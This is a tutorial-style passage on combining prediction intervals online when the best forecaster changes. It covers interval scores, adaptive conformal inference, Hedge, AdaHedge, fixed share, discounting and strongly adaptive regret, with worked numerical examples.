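# Combining Forecasters' Prediction Intervals Online When the Best Forecaster Changes

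## Prediction intervals and the round-by-round setting

A prediction interval is a range of values that a forecaster issues before an outcome is known, with a stated probability that the outcome will fall inside it. A weather service might put tomorrow's maximum temperature between 14 and 21 degrees with 90% probability. Intervals are easier to communicate than full probability distributions, and they are common where several groups forecast the same quantity. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes a large example, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered forecasts of deaths and hospitalizations in the United States and asked every team for a median and for intervals at eleven levels between 10% and 98%.

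Someone who receives several intervals for one outcome usually needs a single interval to act on. They can trust the forecaster with the best record, or weight all the forecasters by their records. Both approaches work as long as the same forecaster stays the best, but often none does. A model that did well in a calm market can do badly in a crisis. In the online version of the problem, forecasts and outcomes keep arriving, and the method that merges the intervals has to update as they arrive, without assuming that the future will resemble the past.

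A forecaster is any model or person that issues an interval every round (many papers say "expert"). There are K forecasters, and the combiner is the algorithm that turns their K intervals into one.

### What happens in a round

Every round t has the same order of events:

1. The K forecasters issue their intervals.
2. The combiner issues one interval, using those K intervals and whatever it has stored from earlier rounds.
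3. The outcome y arrives.
4. The combiner gives each forecaster a loss, which is the number by which it judges that forecaster in that round, and updates the weights.

Gasparin and Ramdas (2025), in *Conformal online model aggregation*, work in this setting and note that the combiner needs only the intervals. Hospitals or firms that refuse to share data or models can therefore still take part. The current intervals, including their widths, are already available at step 2, but the weights that Gasparin and Ramdas use in round t depend only on rounds 1 to t − 1. A forecaster with weight 0.7 therefore keeps that weight for the round even if it has just issued a very wide interval.

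### Coverage and width

Coverage is the share of rounds in which the outcome falls inside the interval, and miscoverage is the remaining share. The target miscoverage is α, so α = 0.1 means a target of 90% coverage. Width is the length of the interval.

Coverage here is an average over time, which is a weaker requirement than a 90% chance of coverage in each round. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) justifies the weaker requirement on the grounds that, if the outcomes are completely arbitrary, guaranteeing coverage of each one essentially requires issuing the whole space of outcomes, whereas average coverage over time is achievable. Some papers require the long-run share of covered outcomes to equal 1 − α, while *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) requires only that it be at least 1 − α.

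A forecaster can achieve 90% long-run coverage on any sequence of outcomes while ignoring the data. Each round, it randomly issues either the whole real line, with probability 90%, or the empty set. None of these intervals is useful. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses this "everything or nothing" construction as a benchmark for uselessness, and proves that a natural strengthening of coverage leads to similarly useless intervals. If a procedure guarantees 90% coverage at every value of the inputs, whatever the distribution of the data, then its intervals have infinite expected width when the outcome is real-valued and no single input value has positive probability.

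Width alone is no better as a criterion, because a forecaster that always issues the empty set has width zero, the smallest possible. The everything-or-nothing forecaster does poorly on average width (90, if outcomes lie between 0 and 100), but a combiner that always took the narrowest interval on offer would pick it in exactly the rounds when it issues the empty set.

Less contrived forecasters can also have the right coverage only on average. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, note that biases can cancel. For example, a forecaster whose 90% intervals cover every outcome in summer and 80% of outcomes in winter reaches 90% over the year, but its coverage is wrong in both seasons.

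### Losses that count both

The usual way out is a loss that charges for width and for misses at once. The building block is the pinball loss, which judges a forecast q of a quantile. For the quantile at level τ, the value that the outcome should stay below with probability τ, the loss is

pinball(q, y) = τ × (y − q) if y > q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y ≤ q.

At τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 when the outcome is one unit above the forecast and 0.05 when it is one unit below. Because of this asymmetry, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is the 95% quantile.

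A central 90% interval [l, u] runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, so it amounts to two quantile forecasts. The interval score, also called the Winkler score, is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y) if y < l, or + (2/α) × (y − u) if y > u,

with no penalty when the outcome falls inside. Allen and colleagues give the identity that links the two losses: the interval score equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses of l (at level α/2) and u (at level 1 − α/2).

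Let α = 0.1, so that 2/α = 20, and let the outcome be 52. One forecaster issued the interval [46, 50], which misses the outcome by 2 and scores 4 + 20 × 2 = 44. Another issued [35, 65], which contains the outcome and scores 30, its width. Lower scores are better, so the wider interval does better here. The pinball losses are 0.3 + 1.9 = 2.2 for the narrow interval and 0.85 + 0.65 = 1.5 for the wide one, and multiplying them by 20 gives the same scores of 44 and 30. If the outcome had been 50.5, the narrow interval would still have missed, but its score of 14 would have been the better one. The two intervals tie when the narrow one misses by 1.3.

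Coverage and score can rank real forecasters differently. Bracher and colleagues compared two influenza models, SARIMA and KCDE, from the 2016/17 season of the FluSight forecasting challenge. The models' 80% intervals had similar average widths. SARIMA's covered 88% of outcomes and KCDE's covered 100%, so SARIMA's coverage was closer to the target. But SARIMA received larger penalties for its misses, and its weighted interval score was worse, at 0.35 against KCDE's 0.25. This score combines the interval scores at several levels with the error of the median.

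A small total loss still does not guarantee the right coverage. Researchers usually measure total loss through regret, which is the combiner's total loss minus that of the best single forecaster over the same rounds. When the problem is to set the radius of an interval around a point prediction, each constant radius counts as a forecaster. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that the everything-or-nothing rule does badly by this measure, with regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds even on simple data.

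Conversely, low regret does not guarantee correct coverage, even when the outcome is constant. Suppose every point prediction is 0 and every outcome is 1. Susmann, Chambaz and Josse (2024), in *AdaptiveConformal*, consider a radius fixed just below 1. It covers no outcomes, but its regret over a given number of rounds can be made as close to zero as one likes. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, discuss the opposite case, where the radius in round t is 1 + 1/√t. It covers every outcome instead of 90% of them, and its regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 20, or 0.002 per round. A bound on regret and a bound on coverage error therefore generally need separate proofs.

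### Conformal prediction and its adaptive version

Forecasters can produce their intervals by any method, but most of the recent literature uses conformal prediction, which builds intervals around any model's point predictions. Suppose we have a model's absolute errors on 99 past cases that it was not fitted to. If the 90th smallest error is 7, the interval for the next case is the new prediction plus or minus 7. If the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, then the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking among the lowest 90, which puts the outcome inside the interval. This holds even if the model is bad, though its large errors then make the intervals wide.

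Drift breaks exchangeability. If errors have lately grown, the 90th smallest of the old ones is too small. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed to keep the recipe and move the level. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), replaces the fixed α with a working value α(t) and updates it after each outcome:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − miss),

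where miss is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it hit, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the working value, so the next interval uses a higher percentile of past errors and is wider. A hit narrows it a little. With α = 0.1 and a deliberately large γ of 0.05, four rounds might go like this:

| Round | α(t) | Percentile of past errors | Result | α(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90.0 | hit | 0.105 |
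| 2 | 0.105 | 89.5 | miss | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94.0 | miss | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5 | hit | 0.020 |

Had round 4 been a third miss, α(5) would have been −0.030. ACI then issues the whole real line, which cannot miss, and α(t) has to rise again. At the other end, a value above 1 gives an empty set, a certain miss, and α(t) has to fall. So it never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Since α(t) is just its starting value plus γ times the accumulated gap between target and misses, that gap stays bounded too. Gibbs and Candès obtain, for any sequence of outcomes whatever,

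|share of misses over T rounds − α| ≤ (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (γT).

With α(1) = 0.1 and the γ of 0.005 that they used in their experiments, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 10,000 rounds, the share of misses must lie within about 1.8 percentage points of 10%. After 1,000 rounds the bound is 18 points, which is too loose to be useful. A γ of 0.05 would shrink it to 1.9 points at 1,000 rounds, but the intervals would swing widely from one round to the next. Choosing γ became the main practical difficulty with ACI.

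In practice ACI does much better than the bound. Gibbs and Candès applied it to daily stock volatility, using a standard volatility model refitted to the last 1,250 trading days, and measured coverage over moving 500-day windows. They showed results for four of the twelve stocks they examined, chosen because the version with α(t) fixed at 0.1 clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, the fixed version failed to cover the volatility of the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage stayed within the range expected from independent draws with a 10% miss rate.

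None of this guarantees coverage in any particular round. Starting from 0.1 with γ = 0.005, ACI can miss 23 times in a row before α(t) drops below zero, and then at least the next seven intervals are the whole line. Average coverage recovers because these useless intervals offset the misses, which is a milder form of what the everything-or-nothing forecaster does. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, raise this objection to long-run coverage in general. They propose summing, over all rounds, the distance between 1 − α and the chance of coverage given the past and the method's own random draws. The everything-or-nothing forecaster is off by 0.1 in nine rounds out of ten and by 0.9 in the tenth, an average of 0.18 per round, so it no longer passes. Their analysis assumes that the data are independent from round to round, an assumption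 ACI doesn't need.

### Three ways to make one interval out of several

ACI corrects one forecaster's intervals. With K of them, the combiner still has to produce a single answer. Take three forecasters with these intervals:

- A: [10, 24]
- B: [13, 20]
- C: [19, 40]

Averaging the endpoints with equal weights gives [14, 28], which has width 14. C's high upper endpoint raises the average upper endpoint, so the interval includes values between 24 and 28 that only C considered plausible.

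Selecting one forecaster returns that forecaster's interval unchanged. Choosing B gives [13, 20], the narrowest of the three. The combined interval then has the same width as B's and misses the outcome whenever B's does.

Weighted majority voting keeps every value covered by intervals that together carry more than half of the total weight. With equal weights, a value must lie in at least two of the three forecasters' intervals, which gives [13, 24], of width 11. This excludes C's long upper tail because neither of the other intervals covers it. If the outcome is 26, the voted interval misses it, although the averaged interval covers it.

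If A has weight 0.6 and the others have 0.2 each, the endpoint average moves to [12.4, 26.4], and the vote now returns exactly A's interval because A alone holds a majority. Voting selects a single forecaster's interval whenever that forecaster's weight exceeds one half.

Unlike averaging, voting can also return a split or empty set. If the three intervals were [10, 40], [12, 16] and [30, 34], an equal-weight vote would return two separate pieces, [12, 16] and [30, 34]. The endpoint average would be roughly [17.3, 30], which is almost exactly the gap between them. If no two of the three intervals overlapped, the vote would be empty. Gasparin and Ramdas note that the vote is a single interval whenever all K intervals share at least one point, and split or empty results almost never occurred in their experiments. Voting does have a weaker coverage guarantee than the intervals it combines.

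Each of these rules needs weights supplied to it (selection gives one forecaster all the weight). If one forecaster were best throughout, a running total of each forecaster's losses would eventually identify it, and Hedge, the classical rule for turning such totals into weights, has a proven bound on regret. But a total counts a loss from a thousand rounds ago as much as one from the last round. This leaves the question of how to set the weights when the best forecaster changes.

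## Hedge and AdaHedge: weighting by cumulative loss

The idea of weighting forecasters by their cumulative loss began with yes-or-no questions. In the weighted majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994, every forecaster starts with weight 1, and the combiner gives the answer with more total weight. Each forecaster that was wrong then loses a fixed share of its weight, such as half.

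Suppose there are 16 forecasters and the best of them makes 10 mistakes. Whenever the combiner is wrong, forecasters with at least half of the total weight were wrong too, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After M mistakes by the combiner, the total is at most 16 × (3/4)^M. The total is also at least the best forecaster's weight, which is (1/2)^10, so the combiner can make at most 33 mistakes, whatever the order of answers and outcomes.

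In 1997 Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire extended the scheme to numerical losses. Their algorithm, Hedge, multiplies a forecaster's weight by exp(−η × loss) after every round and rescales the weights to sum to 1. This gives

weight of forecaster k = exp(−η × L(k)) / [exp(−η × L(1)) + … + exp(−η × L(K))],

where L(k) is the total loss of forecaster k over all earlier rounds and η is the learning rate.

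Hedge's weights depend only on the differences between the forecasters' totals. Suppose one forecaster's intervals have a total width of 100 and another's 110. With η = 0.1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. With η = 0.01, they are 0.52 and 0.48, and with η = 1, the second forecaster's weight is less than 0.0001. As η approaches 0, the weights become equal whatever the totals are. As η grows without limit, Hedge becomes follow-the-leader, which gives all the weight to the forecaster with the smallest total so far.

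The theory defines the combiner's loss as the weighted average of the forecasters' losses, called the hedge loss. A combiner that picks one forecaster at random, with the weights as probabilities, has this loss on average. A combiner that averages endpoints has exactly this loss if the loss is width, and at most this loss if it is the interval score, because the score is convex. The intervals [46, 50] and [35, 65] from the earlier example scored 44 and 30 when the outcome was 52, so the hedge loss with equal weights is 37. Their endpoint average, [40.5, 57.5], covers the outcome and scores 17.

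### Why the regret stays small

The proof for Hedge also follows the total weight. de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, organise it around a second quantity, the mix loss. Let every forecaster start with weight 1/K, and leave out the rescaling, so that the total starts at 1 and shrinks. The mix loss of a round expresses this shrinkage in units of loss:

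mix loss = −(1/η) × ln(total weight after the round / total weight before it).

If every forecaster has a loss of 3, the mix loss and the hedge loss are both 3. The mix loss is lower than the hedge loss when η is above 0 and at least two forecasters with different losses have positive weight.

The mix losses of successive rounds add up to −(1/η) × ln(final total weight). The final total is at least the best forecaster's own weight, exp(−η × L*)/K, where L* is that forecaster's total loss. The accumulated mix loss is therefore at most L* + (ln K)/η. It remains to bound the gap between hedge loss and mix loss, and for losses between 0 and 1 this is at most η/8 per round. Adding the two parts gives, after T rounds,

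regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is large when η is small, because the combiner is slow to shift weight away from bad forecasters, and the second is large when η is large, because the combiner reacts to noise. The terms are equal at η = √(8 ln K / T), where the bound becomes √(T ln K / 2). Apart from lower-order terms, no algorithm has a better guarantee against arbitrary losses.

With five forecasters and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 28.4, or 0.028 per round. Over 10,000 rounds it is 89.7, or 0.009 per round. The bound grows slowly with the number of forecasters, and using 1,000 instead of five only doubles it.

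### Choosing the learning rate

This choice of η requires knowing both T and the range of the losses in advance. If losses within a round can differ by as much as S instead of 1, *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2026) gives √(8 ln K / (S²T)) as the best fixed rate, with a bound S times as large. A common workaround for an unknown T is the doubling trick, which guesses the number of rounds and, each time that number is reached, doubles the guess and restarts the algorithm. Another is to let η fall in proportion to 1/√t.

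Both keep the worst-case guarantee, but at the price of being cautious when the data are easy. de Rooij and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with artificial sequences of 1,000 rounds and two forecasters. In one of them the losses are

- forecaster 1: ½, 0, 1, 0, 1, …
- forecaster 2: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

In every round from round 2 onwards, the forecaster in the lead at the start of the round loses 1. Follow-the-leader therefore loses about 1,000 in total, while each forecaster loses about 500. If the sequences start 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 instead, forecaster 2 takes the lead in round 1 and keeps it. Follow-the-leader then has a regret of only ½, although the losses look almost the same.

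### AdaHedge

van Erven, Koolen and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Hedge*, proposed setting η from the losses observed so far. The algorithm, AdaHedge, keeps Hedge's worst-case guarantee, and its regret stays bounded when the losses are random and one forecaster is better on average. The 2011 version worked in blocks and halved η from one block to the next. The version that de Rooij and colleagues give changes η every round, and it is the one that later work mostly uses.

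The proof for Hedge replaced the gap between hedge loss and mix loss with its largest possible value, η/8. But the combiner can compute the actual gap after every round, and it is often far smaller. It is close to zero when the forecasters have similar losses, or when nearly all the weight is on one of them. AdaHedge adds up the actual gaps and sets

η = ln K / (accumulated gap up to the previous round).

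AdaHedge sets η so that (ln K)/η equals the accumulated gap. Gaps are never negative, so η never increases. The regret is at most twice the accumulated gap.

Suppose two forecasters' intervals always have widths 1 and 2, and the loss is the width. Before round 1 the accumulated gap is zero, so η is infinite. By convention, forecasters tied for the lead then share the weight equally, and the mix loss is the increase in the smallest cumulative loss. In round 1 the hedge loss is 1.5 and the mix loss is 1, so the gap is 0.5. In round 2, η is therefore (ln 2)/0.5, or about 1.39.

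| Round | η | Weight of the narrow forecaster | Hedge loss | Mix loss | Accumulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.500 | 1.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.800 | 1.200 | 1.117 | 0.583 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 0.915 | 1.085 | 1.051 | 0.616 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.967 | 1.033 | 1.020 | 0.629 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.988 | 1.012 | 1.007 | 0.634 |

As the weight moves to the narrow forecaster, the gaps shrink and η settles at about 1.09. The regret never exceeds 0.84, however long the run. Hedge with η = 0.074, the best value for the worst case over 1,000 rounds, would have a regret of about 9.6 on the same widths.

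AdaHedge's weights don't depend on the units. If the widths were 100 and 200, every gap would be 100 times as large and every η 100 times as small, so the two changes would cancel. With a fixed η, the same change of units could move Hedge from nearly equal weights to follow-the-leader.

AdaHedge can still weight the forecasters too evenly. On the sequence where follow-the-leader had a regret of ½, de Rooij and colleagues found that AdaHedge's regret was close to its worst-case bound. The alternating losses keep adding to the accumulated gap, which lowers η and evens out the weights, and more even weights make the next gaps larger. In another sequence, the two forecasters' total losses were 492 and 508, and AdaHedge's weights did not concentrate on the better one, while a fixed η of 1 did very well. De Rooij and colleagues propose FlipFlop, which alternates between follow-the-leader and AdaHedge.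 Its regret is at most 5.64 times that of follow-the-leader, plus 4.64, and it keeps AdaHedge's worst-case guarantee up to a constant factor.

### Widths have no upper limit

Interval widths have no natural maximum, so a combiner that uses them as losses can't fix S beforehand. AdaHedge doesn't need to know it. Let s(t) be the difference between the largest and smallest loss in round t, and let S now be the largest such difference that actually occurred. Then

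regret ≤ √(ln K × [s(1)² + … + s(T)²]) + S × (4/3 × ln K + 2).

If s(t) never exceeds S, the first term is at most S√(T ln K). That is only √2 times the bound for Hedge with a perfectly chosen η, and AdaHedge does not need to know T or S. This is the main reason Gasparin and Ramdas chose AdaHedge to weight conformal intervals by their past widths.

The bound always holds, but it can be large. With five forecasters, 1,000 rounds and a difference of 1 in every round, it is 44. If the difference is 30 in just one of those rounds, the bound rises to about 180, and 124 of that comes from the term with S.

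The effect on the weights can be just as large. Suppose that in round 6 of the table's example, the narrow forecaster issues one interval of width 100 and then returns to width 1. That round adds about 93 to the accumulated gap, which lowers η from 1.09 to 0.0074. The wide forecaster now has the smaller cumulative loss and gets two thirds of the weight. The narrow forecaster needs 93 rounds to catch up, and then about 300 more to reach a weight of 0.9, which it had first passed in round 3.

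An infinite width is worse still, and ACI sometimes produces one by issuing the whole real line. The forecaster's total loss becomes infinite, so its weight is zero from then on, however good its later intervals are. In AdaHedge the accumulated gap also becomes infinite, which makes η zero and gives the remaining forecasters equal weights for the rest of the run.

Gasparin and Ramdas suggest using a bounded, increasing function of the width as the loss. One such function is width/(width + 10), which turns a width of 10 into 0.5, 30 into 0.75 and an infinite width into 1. A forecaster that once issues the whole real line as its interval then loses at most 1 in that round and can recover. But the regret bound now applies to the transformed widths, which can rank forecasters differently from the original widths. A forecaster that alternates between widths of 2 and 30 has an average transformed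 loss of 0.46, while one that always issues a width of 10 has 0.5. The first therefore looks better, although its average width is 16 rather than 10.

Lai and Raskutti (2026), in *Online Localized Conformal Prediction*, avoid infinite widths differently, by keeping the working value α(t) between 0 and 1. They also rescale the widths in every round so that the narrowest counts as 0 and the widest as 1. This bounds the losses, but with two forecasters, the wider one gets the same loss whether its interval is 1% wider or ten times as wide.

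For losses that are finite but occasionally enormous, there is now a more exact theory. Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, assume only that the expected value of |loss|^p is at most some number θ, for a p above 1 and no larger than 2. They prove that the best achievable expected regret grows like

(θT)^(1/p) × (ln K)^(1 − 1/p).

When p = 2, regret grows as the square root of the run's length, so a run eight times as long has 2.8 times the regret, compared with four times when p = 1.5.

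Shibukawa and Ito also show how earlier algorithms for such losses can fail. These algorithms leave a rare spike out of the weight update but still count it in the scale that sets the size of later updates, which makes those updates too small. Their own algorithm also truncates spikes, but a large deviation adds to its scale in proportion to the deviation's size rather than its square. It attains the optimal rate without knowing p or θ. They do not study prediction intervals, and their condition rules out any forecaster with a positive chance of issuing the whole real line, so infinite widths would still need a transform or a cap.

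### Results on real data

Ballarin and colleagues tested these rules on quarterly growth of US GDP. Their forecasts were single numbers rather than intervals, and the loss was squared error. They evaluated 16 ensembles over 48 quarters. Each ensemble had 1,000 neural networks with different random parameters and, in most ensembles, different settings. The table gives the reduction in mean squared error compared with always forecasting the average growth of the estimation period.

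| Rule | Smallest reduction | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8% | 27% |
| Hedge, constant η | 16% | 41% |
| AdaHedge | 29% | 52% |
| Follow-the-leader | 9% | 54% |

Follow-the-leader was the best rule in eight ensembles and AdaHedge in the other eight. But AdaHedge was safer, achieving 41% in the ensemble where follow-the-leader achieved only 9%. Equal weights were at a disadvantage here because some ensembles included badly tuned networks by design.

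The worst-case bound does not explain these gains. For losses between 0 and 1, with 1,000 forecasters and 48 rounds, it allows a regret of 0.27 per round even with the best fixed η. Ballarin and colleagues therefore study bounds that do not grow with T. These assume that every forecaster's expected loss stays constant, and that the best forecaster's expected loss is lower than the runner-up's by a fixed margin. For Hedge with a falling η and losses that are independent from round to round, one such bound is (5 ln K + 25)/margin. With five forecasters and a margin of 0.1, this is about 330, which is lower than the worst-case bound only after more than 100,000 rounds. In their simulations, the actual regret was also well below bounds of this kind.

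Lai and Raskutti used AdaHedge to combine prediction intervals. The forecasters were five versions of their method for building an interval from past errors, which gives more weight to errors from cases that resemble the current one. Each version used a different bandwidth, which determines how close the resemblance has to be, and the bandwidths ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times a rule-of-thumb value. The loss included a penalty for misses as well as interval width, because Hedge on width alone may favour narrow intervals that miss too often.

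On ELEC2, a dataset of Australian electricity prices and demand, the average interval width was 0.3675 for ACI, 0.3377 for the new method with the rule-of-thumb bandwidth, and 0.3351 with AdaHedge choosing among the five bandwidths. All three had coverage close to 90%. Most of the improvement came from using similar cases. AdaHedge narrowed the intervals by less than 1%, a difference smaller than the standard error of 0.008 on each width. Weighting probably helped little because the five bandwidths were similar, but AdaHedge removed the need to pick one in advance.

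### Comparison with one fixed forecaster

All of these regret bounds compare the combiner with a single forecaster that stays the same over the whole run. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the learner does almost as well on average as the best fixed model in hindsight (Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2018, *Online Learning*). This standard is demanding only when one forecaster is good throughout the run.

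Suppose two forecasters issue intervals of widths 1 and 2 for 500 rounds, then swap widths for another 500. Each has a total width of 1,500. A combiner that averages their endpoints with fixed equal weights also has a total of 1,500, so its regret against either forecaster is zero. AdaHedge reacts late to the swap and also ends up close to 1,500. Following the narrower forecaster in each half would give a total of 1,000.

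## Why cumulative weights react late to a switch, and methods that react faster

A shorter version of the last example shows how long the delay is. For the first 100 rounds, forecaster A's intervals have width 1 and B's have width 2. They then swap widths until round 200. Both forecasters' intervals always cover the outcome, and the loss is the width.

After round 100, A's total width is 100 and B's is 200. The gap then shrinks by one unit a round, so A's total stays smaller until the end of round 200, when both reach 300. Hedge always gives more than half of the weight to the forecaster with the smaller total, and the learning rate η only determines how much more. AdaHedge adjusts η over time, but that doesn't change which total is smaller. Both algorithms therefore give A more weight than B in all 100 rounds in which A is the worse forecaster.

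With η = 0.1, Hedge's total loss over the 200 rounds is 300.5, and its regret is only 0.5. In the second half alone, its loss is 193 and B's is 100, so its regret there is 93. The whole-run regret is small because Hedge beat B by 93 in the first half. AdaHedge's second-half regret is slightly higher, above 99, because it puts even more weight on A.

The delay also grows with the length of the history. If A had led for 1,000 rounds, B would need another 1,000 to catch up.

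### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, compared the combiner with the best sequence of forecasters instead of the best single one. Their algorithm, fixed share, adds one step to Hedge. After each round's usual update, it takes a small part σ of the total weight and divides it equally among all K forecasters:

new weight = (1 − σ) × Hedge weight + σ/K.

No forecaster's weight can then fall below σ/K. In the example, Hedge with η = 0.1 has reduced B's weight to 0.00005 by the end of round 100. Fixed share with the same η and σ = 0.01 still gives B a weight of 0.05, and after the swap B's weight takes 24 rounds to overtake A's. Fixed share's regret is 11 on the first half, compared with 7 for Hedge, and 28 on the second half, compared with 93. Its total loss is about 240, well below the 300 of either forecaster.

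| σ (with η = 0.1) | B's weight after round 100 | Rounds after the swap until B leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Hedge) | 0.005% | more than 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 47 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 24 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 6 |

A larger η also speeds up the change. With η = 1 and σ = 0.01, B leads after five rounds, and its weight before the swap is below 1%. The larger η appears to have no drawback in this example only because the widths have no noise.

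The regret bound follows from the argument for Hedge, which tracked the weight of the best forecaster. Now we track the weight along the best sequence, which starts at 1/K. In a round without a switch, at least a fraction 1 − σ of it survives the sharing step. At a switch, the next forecaster has at least σ/K of the total. For losses between 0 and 1 and a sequence with m switches, this gives

regret ≤ (1/η) × [ln K + m × ln(K/σ) + (T − 1 − m) × ln(1/(1 − σ))] + ηT/8.

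Each switch adds ln(K/σ)/η to the regret bound, so a switch adds more when σ is small. The term with 1 − σ comes from sharing weight in all the other rounds. In the example, the bound is 82 and the actual regret against the best sequence is about 40.

The best σ for this bound is m/(T − 1), roughly the share of rounds with a switch. With five forecasters, 1,000 rounds and three switches, σ is 0.003, η is 0.46 and the bound is 116, compared with 28.4 for a single forecaster throughout.

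For some losses the dependence on T is much weaker. Herbster and Warmuth's bound grows like m ln K + m ln(T/m), with no √T term. It covers exp-concave losses, such as squared error on a bounded range, which curve enough to make averaging forecasts especially effective. Width and the pinball loss are piecewise linear, so the bound does not cover them.

Fixed share takes little computation because it keeps one weight per forecaster. Its main weakness is that the best σ depends on the number of switches, which nobody knows in advance.

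### Discounting and sliding windows

Another approach is to let old losses count for less. A sliding window counts only the losses from the last W rounds. Discounting multiplies each running total by a factor λ slightly below 1 before adding the new loss, so a loss from s rounds ago counts λ^s times as much as a new one.

In the example, a window of 50 rounds puts B ahead 26 rounds after the swap. Discounting with λ = 0.95 puts B ahead after 14 rounds, and λ = 0.99 after 49. These delays are the same for any η. But discounting also caps a forecaster's lead at 1/(1 − λ) times the difference per round. With λ = 0.95 the cap here is 20, so at η = 0.1 the worse forecaster still has 12% of the weight however long the other one has been better. A combiner that discounts therefore usually needs a larger η.

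The floor under the weights can matter more than the discount factor. *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting* (Yusupova, Pavlidis and Pavlidis, 2019) demonstrates this with three models that take turns generating the data for 100 rounds each and are weighted by their discounted past performance. With a factor of 0.99 and no floor, the first model kept nearly all the weight for all 300 rounds, because by round 100 the computer had rounded the other two weights to zero. Even with a factor of 0.9, the weight did not shift to the third model after the second change, because that model's weight had become zero by then.

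Adding a constant of 10⁻²⁰ to every weight was enough for the weights to eventually favor the right model under every factor, although with a factor of 0.99 they took about 50 rounds to reflect the first change. With a constant of about 0.0003, the weights reacted to that change faster under a factor of 0.99 than they had under 0.9 with the smaller constant, but they also varied much more in periods without a change. The added constant works much like σ in fixed share.

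### Regret on every stretch of time

Discounting and fixed share both require a guess about how often the best forecaster changes. Other work seeks a guarantee that holds however often it changes. *Adaptive Algorithms for Online Optimization* (Hazan and Seshadhri, 2007) defines adaptive regret as the largest regret over any stretch of consecutive rounds, measured against the best forecaster for that stretch.

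They motivate it with a problem much like the example, in which a driver chooses a route every day, and one route is shortest for the first half of the run and another for the second. Standard algorithms learn the first route, then drift towards an even split between the two, so their regret on the second half grows in proportion to its length. The same can happen in investment. Over the whole run, the regret of Cover's universal portfolio algorithm grows only with the logarithm of T, but the algorithm's adaptive regret can grow in proportion to T.

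Hazan and Seshadhri start a new copy of a standard algorithm in every round. Here each copy, or learner, would be a Hedge algorithm with its own weights on the K forecasters, computed only from the rounds since it started. A second layer weights the learners by their losses and gives the newest learner 1/t of the weight in round t. For any stretch of time, some learner started in its first round and is unaffected by earlier losses, so the second layer only has to do about as well as that learner.

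This requires T learners by round T. The more efficient version keeps only about log T of them. It discards learners so that, for any past round s, at least one remaining learner started in the first half of the time between s and the current round. Discarding learners this way multiplies the learners' own regret bound by a factor of log T.

*A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, 2014) shows that two ways to achieve adaptivity are both fixed share. One restarts algorithms and combines them, and the other adds virtual forecasters that are active only part of the time.

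Adaptive regret, however, is a single number for stretches of all lengths, and for the problem of weighting forecasters it can't be smaller than about √T in the worst case. A bound on it is therefore uninformative for short stretches. Suppose T = 10,000 and the bound is 200. With losses between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed the number of rounds, so any algorithm meets the bound on stretches of 200 rounds or fewer.

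Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, therefore let the requirement depend on the length τ of the stretch:

A combiner's regret on a stretch of rounds is its loss on that stretch minus the smallest loss of any single forecaster on the same stretch. SA-regret(τ) is the largest such regret over all stretches of exactly τ rounds.

An algorithm is strongly adaptive if, for every τ, its SA-regret(τ) is at most R(τ) times a power of log T. R(τ) is the smallest worst-case regret any algorithm can guarantee when the whole problem lasts τ rounds. For K forecasters, it is about √(τ ln K / 2). In the example, SA-regret(100) is 93 for Hedge with η = 0.1 and 28 for fixed share with σ = 0.01.

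### Restarted learners with limited lifetimes

To achieve this, Daniely and colleagues give each learner a fixed lifetime whose length is a power of two. Applied to the weighting of forecasters, a round t goes as follows:

1. For every power of two that divides t, a new learner with that lifetime starts. In round 96 these are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and in round 97 only 1.
2. Every living learner computes its own weights on the K forecasters, using only the rounds since its start.
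3. The second layer picks one learner at random, with probabilities in proportion to the second-layer weights, and follows it.
4. After the outcome, both layers update their weights, and learners at the end of their lifetime drop out.

Nine rounds after the swap, at the start of round 110, these learners are alive:

| Lifetime | Rounds covered | Past rounds with A narrower | Past rounds with B narrower | Favours |
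|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 2 | 110–111 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 4 | 108–111 | 0 | 2 | B |
| 8 | 104–111 | 0 | 6 | B |
| 16 | 96–111 | 5 | 9 | B |
| 32 | 96–127 | 5 | 9 | B |
| 64 | 64–127 | 37 | 9 | A |

A single Hedge that started in round 1 would have 100 rounds in favour of A and nine in favour of B.

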